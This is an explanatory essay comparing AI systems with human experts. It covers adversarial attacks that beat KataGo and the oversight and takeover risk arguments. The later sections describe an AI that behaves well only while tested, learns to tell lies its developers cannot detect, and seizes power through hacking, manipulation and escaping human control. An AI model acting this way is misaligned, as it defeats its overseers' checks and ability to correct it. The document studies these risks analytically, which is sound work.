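- Instrumental efficiency concerns actions. By the agent's own preferences, its strategy is always at least as good as the best one you can think of.

An efficient agent can be wrong. Nobody expects even a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you had good reason to think its estimate would be 10 per cent too high, it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate.

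Yudkowsky's main comparison is with the stock market. The share prices of large American companies sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, but he argues that nobody can reliably predict 10 per cent changes in them a month ahead.

The market example also shows how efficiency differs from per-item superiority, since an efficient agent can still lose to lucky guesses. Suppose 10,000 people guess whether a share will rise or fall in each of the next ten months, with even odds each time. About ten of them will be right every month. In hindsight, these people did better than the market, and the combined human score is 100 per cent. But if nobody could have identified them beforehand, the market made no predictable error.

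In the ten-item table, the AI system fails item 5, which Expert 1 solves. The system could still be efficient if this was a slip that nobody could have predicted, but not if Expert 1 can say beforehand that the system fails problems of that kind and give the right answer herself.

Chess is the example for instrumental efficiency. An ordinary person who sees a strong engine make a strange move should assume that the move is good, because she has no way to find a better one. But according to Arbital, a grandmaster with hours to study the position might find a real mistake, so chess engines are not efficient relative to all of humanity. Engines' past difficulty with fortresses is a possible example.

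Another page by Yudkowsky, Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, puts chess engines at about the efficient level by 2016 because teams of a person and an engine were starting to lose to engines playing alone, though it includes a request for a source. This test of average results is easier to pass than the definition above, because human advice may make an engine worse on average even if a grandmaster can still occasionally spot a real mistake.

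Great success doesn't guarantee efficiency either. A large company can do far more than any one person, but its share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had seen for years that keeping him was a mistake. According to Arbital, the mistake persisted because those investors had no way to profit from correcting it.

Yudkowsky uses efficiency to reject some predictions about very capable AI. Someone might predict that an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible will follow plan X. If you can think of a plan Y that would make more, an efficient AI won't choose X, unless you overlooked a consequence of one of the plans. Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker assumption than efficiency is often enough for an argument, and a commenter on the page doubts that many arguments about superintelligence need efficiency at all.

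Another commenter argues that any superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The argument assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors. If a person could predict one of its errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. The argument depends mainly on the second assumption, because a system can be far better than people at a task without being better at finding its own mistakes. Yudkowsky allows for this on a smaller scale, describing a system that shocks human masters with its play but has strange weak spots, so it still makes some moves the masters can see are wrong.

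### A weakness in Go programs

Go programs turned out to be like this. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines affects how well it plays. When it examines a few thousand positions per move, it is much stronger than any human professional.

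In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any position. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. This won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary used a more serious weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. This adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined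 4,096 positions per move, and 72 per cent when it examined 10 million.

KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. Ratings like Elo can't describe this, because they give each player a single number and predict that the player with the higher number will usually win.

People can exploit the weakness themselves. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, describes how Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo while it examined 100,000 positions per move. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can consistently beat several top programs this way without computer help during the game.

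KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to people, since Pelrine could say beforehand what mistake it would make and how to exploit it. The weakness had hardly affected KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, who rarely created the positions that exposed it. A system with a high average can still do badly when an opponent chooses the items. Suppose that these positions arise in one ordinary game in 100,000. Losing all of those games would lower KataGo's win rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, but an opponent who knows how to create the positions can win most of her games.

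### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and other repairs would hold by training new adversaries against the repaired versions.

They tried two repairs of their own. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type focused too much on small areas of the board. The table lists the best results reported against each version at these search levels, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work.

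| Program attacked | Positions per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 version | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder but didn't prevent them. After the nine rounds, for example, a newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Training the adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, since a program that trains only against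 itself may never learn about positions it doesn't create.

After the original discovery, a contributor to the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new adversary to find another. The later results are closer to the second possibility, but don't fit it entirely. Most of the new adversaries found variations on the same ring attack, so there may be only a few basic weaknesses, each very hard to remove by training. At least one attack was quite different. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing and won 91 per cent of games, though only at lower levels of search.

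Human players find these variations easy. Once an experienced player shows a beginner how to avoid losing a ring, the beginner will usually recognise a slightly different one. KataGo needed thousands of examples and still failed on new shapes. This failure is a predictable error by Arbital's definition, even though nobody can say exactly which shape will beat KataGo next.

Whether KataGo still counts as "superhuman" depends on what the word means. In the strict sense used in the title of the online discussion, a program that strong people can beat doesn't qualify. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with the question and that his group had started putting "typically" in front of the word. "Typically superhuman" describes aggregate superiority well, since aggregate superiority concerns typical games.

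### How strong people and programs are now

KataGo is still clearly ahead of the best human in even games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones on the board. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo* estimates that these were worth about 18 points. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin said before the match that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game.

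The conditions also helped him. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

The result was still a surprise. The Korea Herald reports that in its many unofficial matches, KataGo had never lost to a professional who was given two extra stones, and that some professionals had lost with four. But three games are weak evidence of how large the gap is. If Shin had only a 30 per cent chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three about 22 per cent of the time. He said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

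Shin doesn't seem to have used the ring attack. Reports of the match describe him avoiding fights and protecting his early lead. So the match doesn't show whether the weakness still exists. The newest version in the controlled tests is from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of a later version.

But Shin may have noticed another predictable error. He told The Korea Times that KataGo is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This would make sense, because KataGo plans as if its opponent will play as well as it does. It would therefore rate a gamble that works only if the opponent makes a mistake as pointless, even against a tired human who might well make one. To show that this is an error, someone would have to find riskier moves that win more handicap games than KataGo's own.

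## Superiority across many fields and superiority within one

KataGo plays Go better than any person in an even game, but it can't do anything else. A language model may have more medical knowledge than any lawyer and more legal knowledge than any doctor, but still be worse than the best specialist in each subject. The two systems differ in depth, how good a system is within one field, and in breadth, how many fields it performs in at a stated level.

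The table below gives invented scores out of 100 for the best human specialist in each of four fields and for two AI systems.

| Field | Mathematician | Lawyer | Physician | Chess player | Broad system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 90 | 0 |
| Law | 15 | 95 | 20 | 10 | 85 | 0 |
| Medicine | 10 | 15 | 95 | 10 | 88 | 0 |
| Chess | 40 | 30 | 25 | 95 | 77 | 100 |
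| Average | 40 | 40 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 85 | 25 |

The broad system loses to the specialist in every field, but its average across fields is twice that of the physician, who has the highest average of any person. Although the narrow system beats everyone at chess, its average is lower than any person's.

If each field counts as one item, S_best is 42.5 and the combined human score is 95. The gap is wide because hardly anyone has time to master more than one or two fields. Beating every individual across many fields is therefore much easier for a system than beating the specialists in their own fields. A claim that a system "outperforms any human" over a wide range of subjects may mean only that it does the first.

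Breadth depends on the score required. The broad system scores at least 75 points in four fields, while everyone else does so in one. The broad system does not score 95 or more in any field.

The averages depend on how much each field counts. If chess made up more than about 79 per cent of the total, and the other fields shared the rest equally, the narrow system would come first. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence can't be reduced to a single linear quantity without arbitrary choices. This is a fair objection to any overall score, but it doesn't apply to a system that is at least as good as everyone in every field, because that system scores at least as high whatever the weights. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes a parody of the objection, which claims that because height, volume and weight are all measures of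 largeness, any future machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, even though a cargo ship is larger on all three.

### Generality as a second dimension

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues classify systems by breadth as well as by percentile level. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under this classification, Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, and the early ChatGPT was general but only "Emerging".

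To be rated at a given level, a general system only has to reach that level on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, a system could outperform 99 per cent of skilled adults in 60 fields out of 100, be useless in the other 40, and still count as an "Exceptional" general system.

Two categories are also too few for systems that differ widely in range. A program that only translates and summarises documents doesn't fit well in either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. They grade each system on generality, autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity, and the four grades together form its profile. The paper includes profiles of AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT‑3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools.

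They want to help regulators, and argue that without grades of autonomy, the same rules would apply to very different agents, creating needless barriers for some and leaving dangerous gaps for others. Grades of generality seem useful for the same reason. But generality alone is a poor guide to danger, since a narrow system such as a self-driving car can still kill someone.

A grade also doesn't specify which fields a system covers. Two systems could each match experts in 20 fields and have no field in common. The most informative way to compare a system with experts is to list its level in each field.

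### An uneven ability profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of this kind for abilities instead of professional fields. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on cognitive tests.

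| Ability | GPT‑4 (2023) | GPT‑5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT‑5 has an uneven ability profile, often called "jagged". It got full marks for two abilities and none for storing new memories (learning something and still knowing it later). That weakness affects nearly every profession. For example, a lawyer who forgot each case overnight would struggle no matter how well she reasoned.

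The total score partly hides a zero in a single ability. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent, which sounds close to a complete human mind. Multiplying the ten scores would instead exaggerate the weakness, because a single zero would make the result zero and GPT‑5 would look no better than GPT‑4.

The scale also caps each ability at 10 points, so a system far above any human at mathematics gets the same mark as one that just meets the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose an ordinary educated adult as the reference, rather than the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. A score of 100 per cent would therefore show that a system matches such an adult across the full range of abilities, but not that it surpasses even one specialist. Newer models have also moved well beyond GPT‑5, so its profile is more useful as an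 example of uneven ability than as a description of the systems now in use.

Abilities can also be uneven within one field, and a single score for the field can hide this. Margondai and colleagues cite an older comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The leading AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

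### The case for requiring every field

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". They exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, however good each is at its own task.

The standard for depth is just as high, because the system has to outperform large groups of experts. One suggestion is to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Because some tasks, such as writing a novel, may go better without a committee, the comparison is with the best that people could achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a group of the ideal size.

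Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a lower standard for "full" AGI, which must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No single person can do this, but a large group of top experts could. In the invented table, the system would need to score at least 95 in every field. The page defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms the experts' collective work.

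Genewein and colleagues compare the system with groups of people partly because it is hard to say whether software is an individual or a group. One AI system may run as millions of copies, and it would be arbitrary to compare one copy with one person. The people are limited to 2010 technology, which stops them from building a superintelligence and handing it the task. Greenblatt's definition similarly limits experts to the AI tools of January 2023.

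Their reason for requiring breadth comes from a theoretical measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, which combines an agent's performance on every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score of a = sum over all tasks t of 2^(−K(t)) × V(a, t)

V(a, t) is the total reward that agent a can expect on task t, and K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, and a task whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much.

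Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to what "more intelligent" means. The score is a kind of average, so a system could score very high and still be bad at some things people care about. The requirement to win at "virtually all tasks" doesn't follow from the score and has to be added separately.

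This standard may never be directly testable, since nobody will assign 10,000 experts to one problem for a decade just to provide a baseline. The Navier–Stokes proof is suggestive because mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 90 years, but never as a single coordinated group of that size. It is also only one problem in one field.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that it is a mistake to aim for one system that is good at everything.

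They argue that because resources are limited, a developer must choose between devoting all its computing to predicting protein shapes and spreading the same amount over proteins, laundry and a thousand other tasks. The specialised system should be better at proteins, and they cite AlphaFold as evidence of how much specialisation can achieve.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems. The assumptions that help a method on some problems hurt it on others. A practical version is negative transfer, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same parts of the network.

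The theorem is a good argument against promises of superiority at everything. But it covers all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern for any method to learn. The problems people care about have a great deal in common, including language, logic, and physical cause and effect, so the theorem does not rule out a system that beats people at all of them. Genewein and colleagues accept part of the opposing case, writing that even their theoretical ideal of a general learner might lose to a specialised algorithm on a particular set of tests.

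The argument about resources is stronger, but it assumes equal budgets. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a general model that covers 100 fields. That is $100 million per field, even if nothing the model learns in one field helps it in another. A developer with $20 million for a specialised medical model would have a fifth as much to spend on medicine. General models also have customers in every field, which makes large budgets easier to justify.

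The evidence is mixed on whether general or specialised systems perform better. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's specialised mathematics systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points. They needed days of computing, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, Margondai and colleagues report, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, working in ordinary language within the human time limit. Gemini is a general model, so the broader system did better, though it also benefited from another year of research. In chess and Go, the strongest players are still specialised programs.

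Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system is capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how quickly the system learns a new skill, not by how many skills it already has. They would allow specialised systems to work together, provided engineers design the coordination.

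In practice, this could end up close to DeepMind's definition. Suppose a system can't yet do any job, so its breadth is zero, but it can learn any job in a day and then do it better than the best human. If it can run as 1,000 copies, they could master 1,000 jobs by tomorrow. Genewein and colleagues could count those copies as one system, and they mention training specialist copies and running them in large numbers as one way that societies of AI systems could adapt faster than human ones. So the two groups disagree more about how to build very capable AI than about what it would be able to do.

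They also disagree about whether people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that easily beats him isn't hard to write. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real person has enough of any of these. This seems right, but it doesn't affect whether an AI system can surpass human experts, because that comparison covers what people can do, however small a share of all possible tasks that is.

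### The weakest field

If a system has to match the top experts in virtually every field, it qualifies only when its weakest field reaches that level, and by then it may be far ahead in the others. A commenter makes this argument in response to Greenblatt's post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*. The post defines TED-AI as an AI system that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The commenter expects such a system to seem much smarter than a top expert in more than half of all fields, with surprising weaknesses in a few.

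A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the system's leads over the specialists in ten fields follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smallest of the ten leads is on average 1.54σ below the mean. If the system improves by the same amount in every field, its average lead will therefore be about 1.54σ when it reaches parity in its weakest field.

How impressive that is depends on σ, because the more uneven the system's abilities are, the further ahead it will be. Suppose every field had Elo ratings, as chess does. If σ were 300 points, the average lead would be about 460 points, enough to score 93 per cent against the specialist. If σ were 50 points, the average lead would be about 77 points, enough to score 61 per cent.

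The average lead when a system's weakest field reaches parity also grows with the number of fields, from 0.56σ for two to 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for 100. These figures assume that the fields vary independently. If five of the ten fields depended entirely on one ability, and the other five on another, there would in effect be only two fields. Similarly, splitting medicine into 20 specialities wouldn't raise the average lead much if a system tended to be equally good at all of them.

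"Virtually all" makes the standard easier to meet. If one field in ten doesn't count, the second-weakest field determines whether a system meets the standard, and the average lead at parity falls from 1.54σ to 1.00σ.

Whether or not the leads follow a bell curve, the average of any ten that aren't all equal is between one third of a standard deviation and three standard deviations above the lowest. It is at the lower limit when nine fields are level and one is far ahead, and at the upper limit when nine are level and one is far behind, which is the commenter's case. For example, a system that matched the experts at everything except interpreting images would keep improving in the other fields until its vision caught up.

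The most doubtful assumption is that all fields improve together, since developers can work on the weak ones. Suppose the system starts with an average lead of zero, behind the specialists in five fields and ahead in the other five. If developers improve it only in the five weak fields, and only to parity, its average lead will be about 0.37σ, less than a quarter of the original figure.

Some weaknesses shrink quickly after researchers draw attention to them. GAIA is a set of questions that are conceptually simple for people. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92 per cent and GPT‑4 with plug-ins scored 15 per cent. Margondai and colleagues report that AI agents have since done much better, and that the human advantage has been shrinking on one benchmark after another.

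But developers may focus on the most valuable fields instead of the weakest. Another comment in the discussion predicts that people will work to make AI dominate the most important tasks first and leave many tasks in the old economy until later. Few people would then care about the system's worst fields, and its lead in the important ones would be larger than the model implies. This is partly why Greenblatt now sets aside narrow experience specific to one job.

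There may also be fields where nobody can get far ahead, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe about forecasting. The system's average lead would then grow more slowly than the model implies.

Even with these caveats, a system with uneven abilities that has just caught up in its worst field must be ahead somewhere, and probably in most fields. But its lead could easily be several times smaller or larger than 1.54σ, so the argument doesn't establish that the first TED-AI would be vastly superhuman. The same reasoning applies at lower levels of ability. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them, because current models are.

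### Can breadth produce depth?

An AI system skilled in many fields might achieve more within each one by using what it knows from the others. *Why do people think humans are stupid?* suggests that such a system could "achieve things experts in the individual fields cannot". The claim is plausible, but the post gives no evidence for it.

Suppose that paint manufacturers all know a method for stabilising a chemical, and that a promising drug has failed because it breaks down too quickly. If nobody knows both facts, nobody will think of using the method on the drug, even if both have been known separately for years. A system could make the connection while knowing less about paint than the best paint chemist and less about drugs than the best pharmacologist. It would then have advanced pharmacology while still ranking below the field's top expert.

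With 1,000 specialities, there are 499,500 pairs that might have a connection of this kind. Most pairs probably have few people trained in both, but most also have little to offer each other. If one pair in 10,000 would yield a valuable result, there are only about 50 to find. The system would have to recognise them, which takes judgement as well as knowledge. Good teams of specialists from different fields can already combine what their members know.

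AI systems do have some advantages at this, since language models can take in several books in seconds and copies of a system can share what each of them learns, as Genewein and colleagues point out. They also mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's counter-argument that people communicate slowly, so they have to compress what they know into abstract ideas, which help them understand the world. A machine that can take in and pass on enormous amounts of information may not need such ideas, and so may never form them. If connections between distant fields depend on abstract ideas, more knowledge might help less than expected. Training on human writing seems to give models at least some of these abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

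The unit-distance proof, which used methods from a distant branch of mathematics, is probably the best example so far of broad knowledge leading to a deep result in one field. Both branches belong to mathematics, though, and some people know a good deal about each. It is also hard to tell how much the result depended on the model's range and how much on its skill at working out the details.

Other results are weaker evidence for this. In Epoch AI's mathematics competition, no human team had an expert in all four areas, which gave the AI model an advantage in the total score. This result shows only that a broad system does well on a mixed test. In the persuasion experiments, wide knowledge presumably helped the AI find so many factual claims, but its lead over the coached debaters disappeared once it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did.

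Breadth could also help during training. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. Practice at programming might make a model better at mathematics, for instance, because both require careful steps in the right order. Gemini's Olympiad result fits this idea but doesn't establish it, since the model differed from AlphaProof in many other ways.

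A direct test would use problems that specialists in one field have failed to solve. One version of a model would have access to the literature of every field, and another only to the literature of the problem's own field. Epoch AI's Erdős test already gives models a fixed collection of papers, so researchers could remove the papers from other branches of mathematics and see whether the score falls. However, the model would already have learned much of the removed material in training. A cleaner test would train two models from scratch, one on a narrower range of subjects, but this would cost far more.

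## Risk arguments about losing control of AI systems

The oversight argument is that people could lose control of AI systems because they can no longer tell whether the systems' work is safe. This depends on how a system compares with the people who check its work. The takeover argument is that AI systems could win a struggle for power, which depends on how they compare with whoever would try to stop them. People often shorten both arguments to the claim that AI will be "smarter than humans", which leaves out whom the systems are being compared with.

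### The oversight argument

The oversight argument has three premises:

1. People keep AI systems safe by judging their work, accepting what is good and correcting what is bad.
2. People can't reliably judge work that is beyond their own ability.
3. AI systems will produce work that is beyond people's ability.

If all three are true, people will lose one of their main ways of keeping AI systems safe.

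Premise 1 doesn't compare AI systems with anyone. It also leaves out safeguards other than checking a system's work, such as restricting what the system can do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) illustrates these safeguards with a contractor called Bob. Bob's employer doesn't need him to share her aims, because she can pay him for his work, keep him away from the company's bank account and rely on the law to discourage theft. But if Bob is good enough at hacking, he can get into the account anyway, and if he is good enough at avoiding detection, the law won't discourage him. Security and monitoring therefore have to keep up with the systems' abilities, just as checking does.

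Premises 2 and 3 require comparing the system only with the people who check its work, on the items they check. The best expert in the world is relevant only if she is one of them. The argument requires that, on some items where a serious fault would do great harm, the checkers are unlikely to notice one with the time and tools they have. This condition can hold for a system that is worse than the average expert, and it can fail to hold even when the system is better than the best expert.

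The hypothetical broad system in the earlier table, for example, scored lower than the specialist in each of the four fields. But it scored 85 in law, where the mathematician scored 20, so a mathematician who had to check its contracts would probably miss many mistakes. Similarly, someone who can't read Hungarian can't check even a mediocre Hungarian translation.

A shortage of reviewers has the same effect. Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 changes to its software every day, and five engineers each have time to review 16. Together they see 8 per cent of the changes, so however good they are, they won't find a fault in the other 92 per cent.

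### When checking is easier than producing

Premise 2 is false as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find.

A comment in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a safety plan in which people would use a narrow AI system to help make more powerful AI safe. They would hide enough about the physical world and human biology that the system couldn't model the world well enough to take over, and they would use only the solutions they could verify or test. Under this plan, the system could be far better than any expert at finding solutions, and people would still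 be able to reject the bad ones.

The plan works only where a good test exists. Many decisions have no such test, or none that produces results in time. For example, the full results of a 20-year economic strategy come too late to help anyone decide whether to approve it.

It is also easier to show that something works than that it does no harm. A Lean proof establishes one precise statement, and once people have confirmed that it is the right one, there is little else to check. But a program can do everything its users asked for and also contain a hidden way in for an attacker. If the program does something dangerous in one use out of 10,000, a thousand random tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999^1000).

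Random tests can estimate how often an accidental fault occurs, but they are much less useful if the system can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it. A system whose aims differ from its developers' might be better able to pursue its own aims once it is in use, so it would have a reason to behave well until then. Carlsmith compares this to lying, where parents can easily spot their children's lies but would find it much harder to spot those of an adult far cleverer than they are.

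Correcting the faults that people notice can make the remaining ones harder to find. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it not to tell lies that would be detected. Suppose a system tells 100 kinds of lie, of which its developers can detect 80. If training removes exactly those 80, the system lies less, but the developers' detection rate falls from 80 per cent to zero, so the system looks perfectly honest to them.

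Checking also takes time, which gives people a reason to do less of it. GPT‑5's speed advantage over professionals, for example, almost disappeared once an expert had to review its work and redo the bad parts. A company that skipped the review would save most of that time, and its competitors might then feel they had to do the same.

These limits are not enough to support premise 2 as stated, but the argument needs only a weaker premise, that some harmful work gets through the checks people actually make. The comparison of ability matters because a more capable system will probably produce more such work, and hide it better if it has reason to.

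How much the checkers miss depends on how much better the system is than they are. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that a chess player who is only moderately better than you will usually win but will still make some blunders that you correctly identify. You should respond to a move that looks bad by doubting your own analysis only when the other player is much better than you. Similarly, people who check the work of a slightly better system will miss some faults, but their judgement is still worth something.

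People can also use AI systems to help them check work. This raises D(c, i), because the checker is now a person with a capable assistant. Carlsmith expects such help to be available. But people then need to know that the assistant is reliable. If it shares the first system's blind spots or aims, it may approve work that it should reject.

### The takeover argument

The takeover argument also has three premises in its basic form:

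1. Certain abilities confer power.
2. AI systems will exceed humans in those abilities.
3. The systems' aims may conflict with ours.

Carlsmith gives a more detailed version, with six claims about the period up to 2070. Building AI systems with the relevant abilities will become possible and affordable, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use. Some of the systems in use will seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

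In 2021 he put the probability of all six claims being true at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. His 2021 estimate for the first claim was about 65 per cent, which implies a probability of about 8 per cent that the other five are all true if the first is. Most of his doubt was therefore about what people and AI systems would do rather than whether sufficiently capable systems would exist.

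Joe Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" defines a system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power when done at an advanced level. The tasks listed are scientific research, engineering, hacking, social persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. The system's score on each task in the set must exceed the best human's, S(a) > S_best, but the set can be narrow, so a system could qualify while being hopeless at medicine, law and chess. Several smaller systems working together can also qualify.

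Carlsmith says his standard is closer to necessary than to sufficient for danger, and that he hasn't yet heard of one that is both. Systems that meet his standard may not be very threatening, even together. He also mentions a standard he finds more precise, under which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doesn't think machines have to meet it to be dangerous.

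### Power, aims and planning

The usual argument for premise 1 is that people dominate the planet because of their minds. Chimpanzees are strong, but their survival now depends on human decisions. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. An uneducated person alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people can control much of how they build AI systems.

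The comparison suggests that ability alone is not enough to confer power. Much of what people can do depends on tools, knowledge from earlier generations and cooperation with others. An AI system that was better than every scientist would still need laboratories, materials and time for its experiments.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to reading his book, Bostrom thinks an AI system could use certain abilities to gain the resources it lacks. It could steal hardware and money by hacking, win support and escape human control through social manipulation, and overcome opposition through strategy. He also lists the ability to improve its own intelligence, which could give it the other abilities. A commenter in the guide's discussion, *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, suggests that a system extremely good at manipulation could also improve its intelligence indirectly,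 by persuading human AI researchers to do the work.

Another commenter there worries about systems that outperform everyone in a single narrow field, such as finance or war. Such a system might work within an ordinary hedge fund or army, where nobody would have an obvious reason to stop it until it was too late. Carlsmith agrees that a specialised system can be very dangerous, such as one that is highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself onto them. But he thinks specialisation usually reduces the danger. A system that can do medical research but can't hack, invest or manipulate people could be just as useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. So the risk argument can apply to a system that is superior in only a few fields, though it is easier to make for one that is superior in many.

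The evidence for premise 2 is much stronger for some abilities than for others. The persuasion experiments are fairly strong evidence, but winning over strangers in short text conversations is very different from persuading a general to hand over control of weapons. AI systems have also produced new mathematics, though people directed them in the best-known cases. There seems to be no similarly careful comparison of AI systems with the best military or political strategists.

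Premise 3 doesn't require superiority over anyone, because a system can have aims that conflict with ours at any level of ability. For the conflict to lead to a struggle for power, Carlsmith adds two conditions. The system must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and the model must be good enough to show what the system would gain from having power. He calls the second condition strategic awareness. Roughly, the system needs to predict only about as well as people can what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off. AlphaGo doesn't have strategic awareness, since its model covers only the board.

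Such a system might seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any aim. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off.

### Who the AI would have to beat

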